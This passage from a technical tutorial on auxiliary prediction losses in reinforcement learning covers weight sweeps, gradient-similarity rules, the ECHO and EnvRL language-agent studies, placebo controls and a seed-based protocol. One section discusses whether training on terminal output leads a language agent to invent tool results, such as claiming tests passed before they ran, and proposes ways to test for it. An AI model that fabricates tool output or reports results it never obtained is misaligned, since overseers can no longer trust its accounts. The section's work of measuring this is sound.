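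The placement of the head therefore matters. Garcin and colleagues tried several extra losses on each encoder. On the policy's encoder, dynamics prediction tended to help the two methods that also train on large pooled batches, but not plain PPO. MICo, a loss that arranges features by similarity in value, mostly lowered performance on that encoder, and it also hurt plain PPO when they applied it to the value encoder. If the aim is for the robot to steer around pallets, the distance head belongs on the policy's encoder or on both, because a head on the value encoder alone gives the policy no obstacle features.

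### Alternating phases

Phasic Policy Gradient, or PPG, one of the methods in the same study, separates the losses in time. It runs several rounds of ordinary PPO updates, then pools the data from all of them for an auxiliary phase. During that phase, an extra value head on the policy's encoder trains on the loss

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}\left[(V_{\text{aux}}(o) - \hat V)^2 + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

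where V̂ is the value target for observation o. The second term penalises any change in the policy's action probabilities, and β sets how strongly. The features can absorb information about value while the robot goes on acting almost as before. In the version with one shared encoder, a stop-gradient keeps the value loss out of the encoder until the auxiliary phase begins.

Garcin and colleagues' argument implies that putting value information into the policy's encoder should encourage it to memorise levels, yet PPG does this and performs well. Their experiments with the size of the pooled batch may explain why. The additional updates were the main reason levels became easier to recognise, but performance improved only when those updates used large, varied batches. They suspect that varied data matters more than the exact target because it favours information that holds across levels. A distance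 head could use the same schedule, with the same penalty to protect the policy, and would probably need similarly varied data.

### Finding a starting weight

λ has no natural scale, because changing the units of the target changes the size of the auxiliary loss. The place to compare the two losses is the encoder, where their gradients meet.

Choosing the λ that makes the value gradient and the weighted distance gradient equally long on one batch can give a poor weight, because noise adds to the measured lengths. In the invented warehouse measurements from the section on gradient noise, the value gradient on a batch of 32 has a length of √2.04, or 1.43, and the unweighted distance gradient has a length of √1.125, or 1.06, so this method gives λ = 1.35. But most of the value gradient's length is noise. With the noise removed, the average gradients have lengths of 0.20 and 0.71 and the matching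 λ is 0.28, so the single-batch weight is almost five times too high.

Equal lengths are a landmark for the sweep, and the best weight is often well below that point. A workable procedure is:

1. Estimate the length of each average gradient at the encoder, with the network frozen as in the earlier noise measurement. Divide the value gradient's length by the auxiliary gradient's to get the λ at which they match.
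2. Train with λ = 0 and with a grid of weights spaced by a factor of about three, from a hundredth of the matching value to slightly above it. For the robot, that means 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. Use several seeds for each.
3. Record the value loss, the auxiliary loss, the return and some plain descriptions of behaviour, such as collisions per run and the share of steps spent standing still.
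4. Choose by return and behaviour. If several weights do equally well, take the smallest, which leaves the least bias in the encoder's updates.

Neither the auxiliary loss nor the value loss is a sound basis for the choice in step 4. A larger λ usually lowers the auxiliary loss whether or not the agent benefits, and the value loss can be misleadingly low when the robot never reaches the station.

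Many agents are trained with gradient clipping, which complicates the sweep over λ. Clipping shrinks the gradient whenever its total length exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the value gradient has a length of 0.3. On its own, it would not be clipped. Adding an auxiliary gradient of length 1.2 at right angles to it brings the total length to 1.24. Clipping then scales everything by 0.40, which reduces the value gradient's length to 0.12. The auxiliary loss has slowed value learning by more than half, even though the two gradients don't oppose each other. An engineer can detect this by logging how often clipping occurs at each λ.

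The other complication comes from Adam, a widely used optimiser. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so doubling λ hardly changes how fast the auxiliary head's own weights learn. Doubling λ does change how much each loss contributes to the encoder's updates, but this may be barely visible in the head's learning curve.

The result of a sweep may not carry over to another task. REPPO, the agent in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, trains its value network jointly with latent self-prediction. It computes the target features when collecting the data and then holds them fixed. The weight on this loss was 1 in every environment. Removing the loss had only a small effect on average performance when each round of training used 131,072 steps of experience, but hurt performance more when each round used 32,768. These averages combine environments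 where the loss was crucial with others where it did harm. Because the weight was never varied, we can't tell whether a smaller one would have removed the harm or whether the prediction wasn't useful in those environments. The paper advises engineers to test the loss on their own task.

### Constant and decaying weights

A constant λ is the simplest choice, and the auxiliary gradient often shrinks by itself as the head learns. *EnvRL* reduces the weight deliberately. Its language agents do household tasks in a text world called ALFWorld and buy products in a simulated shop called WebShop, while training on next-observation prediction and inverse dynamics. Both auxiliary losses follow a cosine schedule:

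$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where t is the training step and T the total number of steps. Starting from 0.2, the weight is still 0.17 after a quarter of training, 0.10 at the halfway point and 0.03 after three quarters. A straight line between the same endpoints would already be down to 0.15 after the first quarter. The reasoning is that the agent should learn how its environment works first and concentrate on reward later.

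The table gives success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. The average weights follow from the schedules.

| Auxiliary weight | Average λ | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Cosine decay from 0.1 | 0.05 | 76.3% | 64.9% |
| Cosine decay from 0.2 | 0.10 | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| Linear decay from 0.2 | 0.10 | 76.3% | 64.2% |
| Constant 0.2 | 0.20 | 74.2% | 62.8% |
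| Cosine decay from 0.4 | 0.20 | 72.3% | 57.8% |

Decaying the weight from 0.2 beats a constant 0.2 on both benchmarks, and does so again when a stronger training method replaces GRPO. The margins of 3 to 4 points are close to the spread between seeds, but their consistency makes chance a less likely explanation. The comparison can't separate the timing of the weight from its total amount, because a constant 0.2 applies twice as much auxiliary training as a decay from 0.2. A constant 0.1 would be a fairer comparison. In the one pair of rows with different timing but the same average weight, 0.20, the constant weight does better than decay from 0.4, perhaps because 0.4 is too strong at the start. The results are fairly good evidence against large weights, but weaker evidence for decay.

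There is also a theoretical reason to lower λ late in training, since the best weight for reducing noise shrinks as bias accumulates. That argument doesn't apply when the head is meant to preserve a fragile feature. If the pallet feature doesn't help reduce the value loss, the encoder may lose it once λ reaches zero.

*EnvRL* also reports results with one objective removed, which help in deciding which loss to weight more heavily. With inverse dynamics alone, the model reached 71.9% on ALFWorld, no better than with no auxiliary loss, but 66.0% on WebShop, almost as high as with both losses. *EnvRL* attributes the difference to ALFWorld's observations, which already reveal the action, so the model learns little from inferring it.

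Early results are a poor guide to which setting will work best in the end. *EnvRL*'s agents sometimes lagged behind the plain agents at first and then overtook them. In Liu and Borisyuk's experiments, heads that classified the agent's situation slowed early learning but produced better final policies. A sweep that stops every run after a tenth of the training budget could therefore discard the best setting.

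### Using the auxiliary gradient only when it agrees

Instead of following a schedule, a training program can adjust λ from the gradients themselves. GradNorm, for example, uses gradient lengths to balance several losses so that the network learns every task well. That is the wrong goal here, because the distance prediction matters only as far as it helps the robot. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* looks at direction instead. It computes the cosine of the angle between the main gradient and the auxiliary gradient at the encoder:

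$$\cos(g_v, g_a) = \frac{g_v \cdot g_a}{\|g_v\|\,\|g_a\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The simpler version of the rule adds the auxiliary gradient in full when the cosine is zero or positive, and drops it when the cosine is negative. Another version multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine, treating negative cosines as zero.

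One of the paper's toy examples has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The main loss is θ₁² + θ₂², lowest at (0, 0), and the auxiliary loss is (θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)², lowest at (1, 1). At (2, 0.5) the main gradient is (4, 1) and the auxiliary gradient is (2, −1). Their dot product is 4 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 7 and their lengths are 4.12 and 2.24, so the cosine of the angle between them is 7/(4.12 × 2.24) = 0.76. The table compares a step on the main gradient alone with a step on the sum of the two gradients, at a learning rate of 0.1.

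| Weights | Main gradient | Auxiliary gradient | Cosine | Main loss now | After a main-only step | After a step on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | (4, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.76 | 4.25 | 2.72 | 2.21 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (1.6, 0.4) | (−0.4, −1.6) | −0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The auxiliary gradient speeds up the descent far from both minima and slows it nearer to the main minimum. At (0.5, 0.5) the two gradients cancel, so an agent that always adds them stops there with a main loss of 0.5. The rule drops the auxiliary gradient in the last two rows, so the main loss can go to zero.

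The paper proves that, with small enough steps, the rule still reaches a local minimum of the main loss. The proof doesn't cover how quickly it gets there, and in one of the toy examples the rule converges more slowly than training on the main loss alone. The proof also assumes that the main update is the gradient of a fixed loss, which isn't true of a value update with a bootstrapped target, because the target changes during training.

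The rule worked well when the auxiliary signal was useful at first but later became misleading. The researchers trained a teacher in small grid worlds that contained two kinds of reward, then removed the larger kind and trained a new agent with the teacher's policy as a guide. Across 1,000 such worlds, agents without the teacher averaged slightly more than 1 point after 10,000 steps. Agents that always added the gradient for imitating the teacher levelled off at about 1 point, and agents that used the cosine rule averaged 3. But when the teacher was perfect, the rule did worse than always adding the gradient, because noise in the gradients sometimes made the teacher's good advice appear harmful.

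Liu and Borisyuk tested whether the cosine can identify useful heads and got much less encouraging results. Their agents search a square arena for a hidden platform in a simulation of the Morris water maze, which researchers use to study rodent navigation. The only landmark is a small poster on one wall. Ten agents trained with each auxiliary task, such as naming the wall they faced, naming their quadrant or estimating their distance from the platform. To limit noise, Liu and Borisyuk compared auxiliary gradients from batches of 1,600 steps with main gradients from batches of 25,600, at eight points in training.

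Almost all the average cosines were slightly above zero, and they had no clear relation to which tasks helped. Predicting a category, such as the wall or the quadrant, improved the final policies, while most tasks that involved predicting a number had no significant effect, even though the two groups had similar cosines.

The studies conflict less than they seem to. Imitating a teacher directly affects the agent's choice of action, so its gradient can agree or disagree with the policy's. A head that predicts the quadrant builds features that the policy may use only thousands of steps later, but the cosine similarity measures only the current step's gradients. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* acknowledges that a perfectly aligned auxiliary gradient would amount to a higher learning rate, and that most of the benefit comes from gradients that don't align perfectly.

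When the true cosine is near zero, the rule's decisions also depend mostly on noise. If the true cosine is 0.02 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the rule keeps the auxiliary gradient on the roughly 58% of batches where the estimate is positive, which has about the same effect as halving λ. A running average of the cosine is more reliable. A clearly negative average is a reason to reduce the weight or look for a fault, but an average near zero is not a reason to remove the head.

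### ECHO, from the loss to the sweep

Language agents that work in a computer terminal show what these choices look like in a large system. The model writes a command, a program called the harness runs it, and the terminal's output becomes part of the text that the model reads before its next command. Training with GRPO rewards the model for completing the task and normally applies no loss to the terminal's output. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, added one:

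$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{env}}, \qquad L_{\text{env}} = -\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{t \in O'} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

O' is the set of positions in the text that hold the terminal's real output, and |O| is the number of positions in everything the harness returns. The loss is small when the model gives each token of the terminal's output a high probability given the text before it. GRPO has no value function, so this tests auxiliary prediction but not value learning. This is the most complete form of joint training because the model's usual output layer makes the predictions, so there is no separate head to delete afterwards. The loss adds little computation because the model already computes these probabilities while processing the text.

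The reason for adding the loss is that successes are rare. The smaller model often solved the task in fewer than 15% of attempts. When all 16 attempts in a group fail, GRPO provides no learning signal, even though the terminal has returned many error messages and file listings. The harness also returns warnings about badly formatted commands, but Shrivastava and colleagues left these out of the loss because the model memorised them within about 60 training steps.

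They trained three starting models for 500 steps, with and without the extra loss. The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved the task, on 100 held-out tasks similar to the training tasks and on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark.

| Starting model | Held-out tasks, GRPO | Held-out tasks, ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0, GRPO | TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 63.7 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
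| Qwen3-8B after expert demonstrations | 63.5 | 73.1 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 65.0 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

The paper's headline result is that ECHO doubles the TerminalBench-2.0 score. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points if the errors are independent. The 14B model's gain of 5.6 points is well above that. The first model's gain of 2.5 points could be chance, and the model that had seen demonstrations barely improved. The gains on the held-out tasks are more convincing, at 5 to 10 points for all three models.

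ECHO also made the models much better at predicting terminal output. On attempts by a different, stronger model, Qwen3-8B's average loss per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on the held-out tasks, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct token rose from 75% to 93%. On less familiar tasks, that probability rose from 63% to 73%. GRPO alone raised success rates substantially but hardly changed these figures, so a model can get better at the tasks without getting better at the predictions. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that ECHO's additional gains come from understanding how terminals respond, but the placebo results in the next section cast doubt on this explanation.

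The sweep for λ covered 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Weights from 0.01 to 0.05 worked. Smaller weights made the auxiliary gradient too weak to improve the predictions reliably. At 0.1, the policy stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, training could collapse into attempts whose terminal output was easy to predict but useless for the task. The main text gives 0.05 for all reported runs, but the appendix lists 0.02 for the model that had seen demonstrations.

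The auxiliary loss adjusts the probabilities of output that has already appeared and never rewards a command for producing predictable output, so the collapse isn't reward exploitation, though it resembles it. More likely, a strong auxiliary gradient damages the policy through the shared weights, and the damaged policy issues repetitive commands whose output is easy to predict. Once all 16 attempts in a group fail, GRPO supplies no gradient to pull the model back. The warehouse robot could fail similarly by parking in front of a wall, where its distance head would be almost perfectly accurate. The auxiliary loss would be low in both cases, so the robot's failure would show up only in a count of its deliveries.

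Like ECHO, *EnvRL* adds next-observation prediction to GRPO, but its best starting weight for the 1.5B model was 0.2, the value at which ECHO could collapse. The two systems differ in how they construct prediction examples, the length of the observations and the decay of the loss weight. A published λ is therefore a poor substitute for a sweep, even when it comes from a method whose description is almost the same.

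Shrivastava and colleagues also tested the extreme case of no reward by training their strongest 8B model for 100 more steps on the terminal's output alone. Success on the held-out tasks rose by at most 3.8 points. On two less familiar sets of tasks, it rose by 10.0 and 5.2 points once they kept only attempts in which every command was valid, and on a third it fell by 3.9. These figures are biased upward because they are the best results from each run. Without the filter, the model could learn to predict its own mistakes, such as malformed commands and loops, so the data for an auxiliary loss needs to be chosen as carefully as its weight.

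### Does predicting tool output teach a model to invent it?

A common objection to this kind of training is that a language model rewarded for predicting what the terminal will print may start printing that itself, because it writes by predicting the next token. An agent that has just written the command to run its tests might continue with "all tests passed" before the harness has run anything. Engineers usually exclude tool output from the loss partly for this reason. The danger is greater than with the warehouse robot, whose distance head doesn't directly control its wheels, because a language model's predictions and behaviour come from the same layer.

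The trouble may be smaller than this suggests. ECHO applies the loss only where real output appears, after the harness has taken over, so the model isn't learning to continue its own turn with output. Its harness runs the first command in whatever the model writes, so invented text after a command doesn't replace the real result. *EnvRL* splits its transcripts into separate examples, each with an observation, an action and the next observation, which keeps the prediction task further from the agent's ordinary turns.

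The results offer some indirect reassurance. Success rates rose in ECHO, where unit tests check the final state of the computer, and a model that imagined its results would tend to fail those tests. On TerminalBench-2.0, Qwen3-8B also ran out of time in 9.0% of attempts instead of 19.8%, and wrote 30% fewer tokens. Frequently inventing output would probably have had the opposite effect. But neither study reports how often its models invent output, so the objection remains plausible and untested. Success rates can rise even if models invent output more often in the attempts that fail. A model might also describe imaginary results in its final message to the user, which the unit tests don't check.

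An engineer could easily test whether the auxiliary loss leads the model to act on predicted terminal output instead of real output. They could count how often the model writes something formatted as terminal output before the harness replies, with and without the loss. They could also make a tool return nothing and check whether the model reports a result anyway. A subtler check would replace the real output with something unexpected, such as a failing test when the model would likely have predicted a pass, and see whether the next command fits the output it received or that prediction. A model that predicts terminal output well may be more likely to act on its predictions, so this last check is worth running at every λ in the sweep.

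## Testing whether the prediction caused the improvement

A sweep over λ can show that an agent does better with an auxiliary head, but not why. Suppose the warehouse robot delivers 70% of its parcels with a distance head and 55% without one. The head may have taught the encoder about obstacles, but it also added a second gradient and more computation, which might have helped regardless of what the head predicted. If a head trained on scrambled distances works just as well, the warehouse doesn't need range sensors, and the higher delivery rate is no evidence that the encoder represents obstacles.

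Comparing the robot with and without the head shows whether performance rose. To find out whether the content of the prediction caused the improvement, an engineer also needs to test a head trained the same way to predict a meaningless target. Most published experiments omit this test.

### Gains over an agent with no head

The best-known early gains came from UNREAL, which Jaderberg and colleagues built by adding three losses to A3C, an actor-critic agent with a memory. One loss trained heads to control pixel changes, another trained a head to predict the next reward, and the third trained A3C's value head again on recent experience. Across 13 levels of a 3D game, the average score rose from 54% of a human expert's to 87%, and UNREAL reached A3C's best score about ten times faster on average. Each loss helped when added alone, and combining them helped more.

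These averages come from the best three runs in a search over settings such as the learning rate. Using only the best runs favours methods whose results vary widely. If two methods both average 50 points over 50 runs, with standard deviations of 10 and 20, their best three runs will average about 69 and 88. Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted every run in the search, and UNREAL did better there too, so picking the best runs is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

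"Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks" provides limited evidence about what caused the improvement. The replayed value loss has no new target, so its benefit must come from the extra training. On three maze levels, learning to control pixel changes worked best, followed by predicting them and then by reconstructing the image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to worse final scores than plain A3C. All three tasks add a head and a gradient, so the choice of target seems to matter, although the heads also differed in how they learned.

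KataGo is a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, but the value head gets only one noisy label per game, a win or a loss. So Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, added heads that predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership error is large in that corner, while the win-or-loss error doesn't show where the mistake was.

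Wu then ran shorter training runs of about two days, removing one component at a time. Without the ownership and score heads, the program's rating was 1139 instead of 1329, a gap at which the stronger player wins about three games in four. The full program reached 1139 with about 60% of the computation. Removing a head that predicts the opponent's reply lowered the rating less, to 1255. The ratings come from about 147,000 games, so they are precise for each trained network, but there was only one training run per condition, so it's unknown how much a new seed would change the result. Wu suggests that, in general, predicting the parts of an outcome helps when the outcome is a sum or logical combination of them. This is plausible, but Wu didn't test it by training with scrambled ownership maps.

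Auxiliary heads don't help everywhere. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (Lange, Krystiniak and colleagues, 2023) tested them on five simulated control tasks in which the agent observes a list of measurements instead of an image. The study added predictions of the next observation, the change in the observation, or the reward to two actor-critic methods, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, with five seeds per condition. The predictions made little difference on a simple pendulum but clearly helped on harder tasks, such as making a humanoid walk. Predicting observations generally worked better than predicting rewards. On a task where a robot arm slides a puck to a goal, plain TD3 learned nothing, but TD3 with observation prediction partly solved it. Soft Actor-Critic did not improve in the same way.

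Some of these gains may come from a bigger network. For the one-legged Hopper robot, a separate encoder turned 14 observation and action numbers into 494 features, while the plain agent received only the raw numbers. Training with the encoder also took two to three times as long. Comparing prediction targets is more informative, because the encoder was the same size for all of them. But the puck task's reward stays constant until the arm hits the puck, so a reward head has almost nothing to learn there at first. The reward head's poor results on this task therefore don't show that observation prediction is especially good.

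The same difficulty affects *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li et al., 2026), a much larger study of MR.Q, the agent whose encoder learns to predict rewards, dynamics and the end of an episode. The study trained single agents on many tasks at once, with five seeds. In ten domains, MR.Q matched or beat Newt, an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. When one agent learned 200 tasks together, MR.Q led early, but the two finished about level. On 28 unseen tasks, MR.Q scored 0.62 after brief further training, and Newt scored 0.55.

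Newt differs from MR.Q in many ways, so comparing MR.Q with TD3 without an encoder is a better test of prediction. MR.Q did better than TD3 in three of four domains and about as well in the fourth. Its features also varied in more directions. On one set of tasks, it took 89 directions to account for 95% of their variance, compared with 21 without the encoder. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that predictive representation learning is critical, but their comparison removes the whole encoder, not only the predictive losses. An encoder trained by the value loss alone might have given some of the same benefit. TD3 without an encoder also matched or beat Newt in all four domains, so doing at least as well as Newt didn't require prediction. In a smaller test on two simulated robots, predictive representations improved PPO at all four network sizes, while making plain PPO larger barely helped.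 This is some evidence that network size doesn't explain the improvement.

### Controls for the content of a prediction

Each of these controls tests a different explanation for the robot's higher delivery rate.

| Control | Version for the warehouse robot | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No head | Train on the main losses alone | Whether performance rises at all |
| Equal compute without a target | Spend the head's computing time on extra passes over the main losses | Whether more training is enough |
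| Shuffled labels | Pair each image with a distance from another run | Whether the labels have to match the images |
| Random labels | Predict the output of a fixed random network for each image | Whether any learnable target is enough |
| Target as an input | Give the robot the distance reading directly | Whether having the information is enough |

Labels reshuffled in every batch and labels from a fixed random network can have very different effects on the encoder. Suppose four images have true distances of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 metres. With the true labels, a head can reach zero error only if the features distinguish the images. If the program reshuffles the labels in every batch, each image is equally likely to get any of the four, so the best prediction is 2.0 metres for every image, with a mean squared error of 1.25. The head can learn this without using the features, after which it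 sends the encoder no useful gradient. A fixed random network gives each image the same label every time, so the head keeps training the encoder to distinguish images. InFeR's heads, which reproduced random functions of the screen, improved Atari agents in this way.

If predicting distances works better than predicting reshuffled labels but only as well as predicting the output of a fixed random network, the robot benefits from a learnable target and doesn't need distances in particular. The labels should be shuffled across different runs, because neighbouring frames have nearly the same distance and swapping their labels would leave them almost correct. Each placebo target also needs its own sweep over λ. Otherwise the true target might do better only because the size of its gradient happened to suit the chosen λ.

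*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) compared predicting depth, the distance to whatever is in view, with receiving it as an input. The agents searched 3D mazes for a goal, collecting fruit on the way. One version received depth as an extra input. Another received only colour images and had to predict a coarse depth map of 4 × 16 points. Predicting depth gave significantly better results than receiving it, so access to depth can't explain the gain. An agent can learn to use a depth input only through the main losses, which depend on rare rewards, whereas the depth head's own loss trains the encoder at every step.

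Predicting which of eight distance bands each point fell into worked better than predicting its exact depth, even though the bands contain less information. This suggests that how easily a target can be learned matters as well as what it contains, so the experiment doesn't show that the target had to be depth.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. The area under the learning curve was 42% to 163% larger with a depth head than without one across five mazes, averaged over the best five of 64 runs. But Mirowski and colleagues clipped the rewards of the agent without the head, because it was unstable otherwise. With clipping, that agent received the same reward for an apple worth 1 point as for a goal worth 10. The agent with the depth head learned from the unclipped rewards, so the comparison mixes the effect of the head with the effect of clipping.

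### The same prediction as a reward and as a loss

The most thorough test of these explanations so far is *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, July 2026), a study of language agents. It lists 74 training runs, each with its own settings, and Wang registered predictions of the main runs' results before they finished. At each step, the model writes a short prediction of its next observation, covering its location, whether objects are visible and the state of any container. A program gives the prediction a score Φ between 0 and 1. Wang used this signal either as a reward or as an auxiliary loss.

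The agent receives a reward of λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁) at each step, with λ = 0.1. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate scores cancel, so these rewards add up to λ times the change from the first score to the last. This total is at most 0.1, while success in the household tasks of ALFWorld earns 10, so the prediction reward looks too small to do harm.

The trouble comes from how GRPO compares attempts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

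$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt in the group fails, the rewards differ mainly through the predictions. Writing C for the shared task reward and sᵢ for the total change in attempt i's prediction score gives Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ, and therefore

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s+\epsilon}\approx\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

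The weight λ cancels, so reducing it to 0.01 changes nothing. For example, four failed attempts with s = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have rewards that differ by at most 0.06, but the best predictor gets an advantage of 1.34. If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets 1.73. Predicting slightly better while failing therefore counts nearly as much as solving the task. The cancellation is approximate and holds only while differences in prediction are larger than both ε and the differences caused by a small penalty for invalid actions.

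On ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop, all eleven runs that kept this reward and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting their observations perfectly while solving almost no tasks. One collapsed model repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy one. This resembles the "dark room" problem, which asks why an agent that acts to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room. Reducing λ tenfold did not prevent the collapse. Removing the division prevented it, but the agent then solved 52.9% of tasks, compared with 57.9% for an agent trained the same way without the prediction reward.

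The risk of collapse depends on how the algorithm computes advantages from rewards. An agent trained with the same prediction reward did not collapse under PPO, which uses a learned value function instead of group statistics. Wang also cites two systems, RWML and VAGEN, in which other rewards for modelling the environment worked. The result is therefore evidence of a risk in using this kind of reward with GRPO's normalisation, not in using prediction rewards generally.

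### Placebos that matched the true target

The auxiliary loss, which has a weight of 0.1, trains the model to give the correct prediction text a high probability. The text is not part of the reward. Wang compared this loss with several placebos on ALFWorld, using a model with 4 billion parameters. The table shows results for one seed on 140 games.

| Training condition | Tasks solved | 95% interval |
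|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss | 42.9% | 35.0–51.2% |
| Twice as many passes over the data, no target | 48.6% | 40.5–56.8% |
| True next observation | 68.6% | 60.5–75.7% |
| True texts shuffled between steps | 81.4% | 74.1–87.0% |
| Unrelated words in the same format | 87.1% | 80.5–91.7% |
| Unrelated words without the format | 67.9% | 59.8–75.1% |

The three placebos average 78.8%, against 68.6% for the true target. At a second seed, shuffled text, the only placebo with a full evaluation, reached 67.9%, against 57.9% for the true target. Adding computation alone gave little or no gain, as did replacing the auxiliary gradient with random noise of a similar size. Wang concludes that training on almost any new text helped by regularising the model, and that learning about the environment played no measurable role. The same could be true of ECHO, whose gains were not tested against a placebo.

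The evidence that the placebos matched the true target is stronger than the evidence that they beat it. The intervals in the table cover only chance variation over the 140 games, and a new seed could change a result by much more. Evaluations during training are less precise but include a third seed for shuffled text. In these, the true target scored 69.3%, 63.5% and 50.0%, and shuffled text scored 76.0%, 60.4% and 48.9%. The mean paired difference (true target minus shuffled text) is −0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −14 to +12. Correct content could therefore still raise or lower the result by several points.

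Three seeds are barely enough to establish the gain itself. In the full evaluations, training with the true target scored 25.7, 17.2 and 3.5 points higher than training without an auxiliary loss. The average gain is 15.5 points, but the same calculation gives an interval of −12 to +43. A real gain is likely because all three differences are positive, but its size is very uncertain.

Training with the true target became unstable in the 8-billion-parameter model. One seed reached 85.0%, well above the 45.0% without an auxiliary loss, but the other two collapsed to zero, one of them after reaching 71.9%. A single run with shuffled text reached 79.3%, and one of the seeds that had collapsed no longer did so when the weight of the true target was halved. These results suggest that accurate targets at full weight are riskier for the larger model, but there are too few runs to be confident. Even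 if every run had a two-in-three chance of collapsing, the shuffled-text and half-weight runs would both avoid it about 11% of the time. GRPO's normalisation can't explain this collapse as it did the one with the prediction reward, because it doesn't act on the auxiliary loss.

The gain was not reliable in the other environments. On WebShop, agents trained to predict the true target solved 63.0% of tasks with one seed and 46.0% with another, compared with 60.0% without prediction and 67.0% with shuffled text. In a synthetic game with hidden rules, the scores were 17.1% with the true target, 15.0% with shuffled text and 10.7% with plain GRPO, differences small enough to be due to chance. Most conditions had only one seed, and all the main comparisons used one family of language models, one agent framework and one prediction design. The ALFWorld runs used only a quarter of the usual training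 budget.

Wang's study can't settle why auxiliary losses helped elsewhere. A pretrained language model already has rich features, so training it to write text in a fixed format might help even if the text is wrong. By contrast, a robot's encoder that starts from random weights has to learn to detect the pallet. The target in Wang's study was also a short summary, which might leave out details that matter for the task.

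There is some direct evidence from other settings that the choice of prediction target matters. For Hara and Suzuki's robot arms, predicting the hand's position and predicting the cube's position had opposite effects, which a general benefit from extra training would not easily produce. An engineer should therefore test placebo targets on the task in question rather than assume that they will or won't work as well as the true target.

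### A protocol for the warehouse robot

The number of seeds largely determines what such an experiment can show. The three paired gains from Wang's true target have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the robot's results vary by a similar amount, the 95% confidence interval for an average difference would be roughly:

| Seeds per condition | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±28 points |
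| 5 | ±14 points |
| 10 | ±8 points |
| 20 | ±5 points |

Ten seeds are a reasonable minimum for a claim about a gain of 10 points or more. Smaller gains need 20 or more, unless a pilot shows that the results vary less. The protocol could then be:

1. Before the main runs, write down the main measure, the training budget, the number of seeds and the smallest difference that would matter. For the robot, record deliveries and collisions separately, since a head might improve one and worsen the other.
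2. Tune every condition with the same number of trial runs, including a separate λ for each placebo. Then fix the settings and use new seeds for the real comparison.
3. Train with no head, the true distance, shuffled distances and a fixed random target, using at least ten seeds for each. Add the equal-compute control and the version with distance as an input. If the budget is tight, give these two fewer seeds and treat their results as preliminary.
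4. Evaluate the final network from every run, not the best checkpoint or the best few runs. Use the same several hundred test episodes for all of them. With 140 episodes and a success rate near 50%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 4 points, which falls to about 2 with 500.
5. Subtract the results seed by seed and calculate a confidence interval across seeds. Don't pool all the episodes as if they were independent, because episodes from one trained network share that network's luck.
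6. Count failed runs separately. Two failures in three runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 21% to 94%. Even ten runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 28%.
7. To judge whether the head helped, compare the true target with no head. To judge whether distance mattered, compare it with both placebos. If an interval includes zero, the result is inconclusive unless the whole interval is also smaller than the difference that would matter. With a threshold of 5 points, for example, an interval from −3 to +4 supports the claim that the content made no important difference, but one from −14 to +12 doesn't.
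8. Repeat the main comparisons in a second warehouse layout before making a general claim about distance prediction.

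## Heads that predict cost, failure and harm

If a warehouse robot earns reward only for deliveries, a head that predicts reward can ignore collisions. An engineer who wants features that distinguish safe aisles from dangerous ones can record collisions as a separate signal and train a head to predict them.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

A cost signal marks unwanted events with a number that is separate from the reward. The robot's cost could be 1 on any step when it hits something and 0 otherwise. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest return among those that keep the expected cost within a budget β:

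$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \beta$$

Here J is the average return and J_C is the average total cost of a run. Many algorithms discount cost in the same way as reward.

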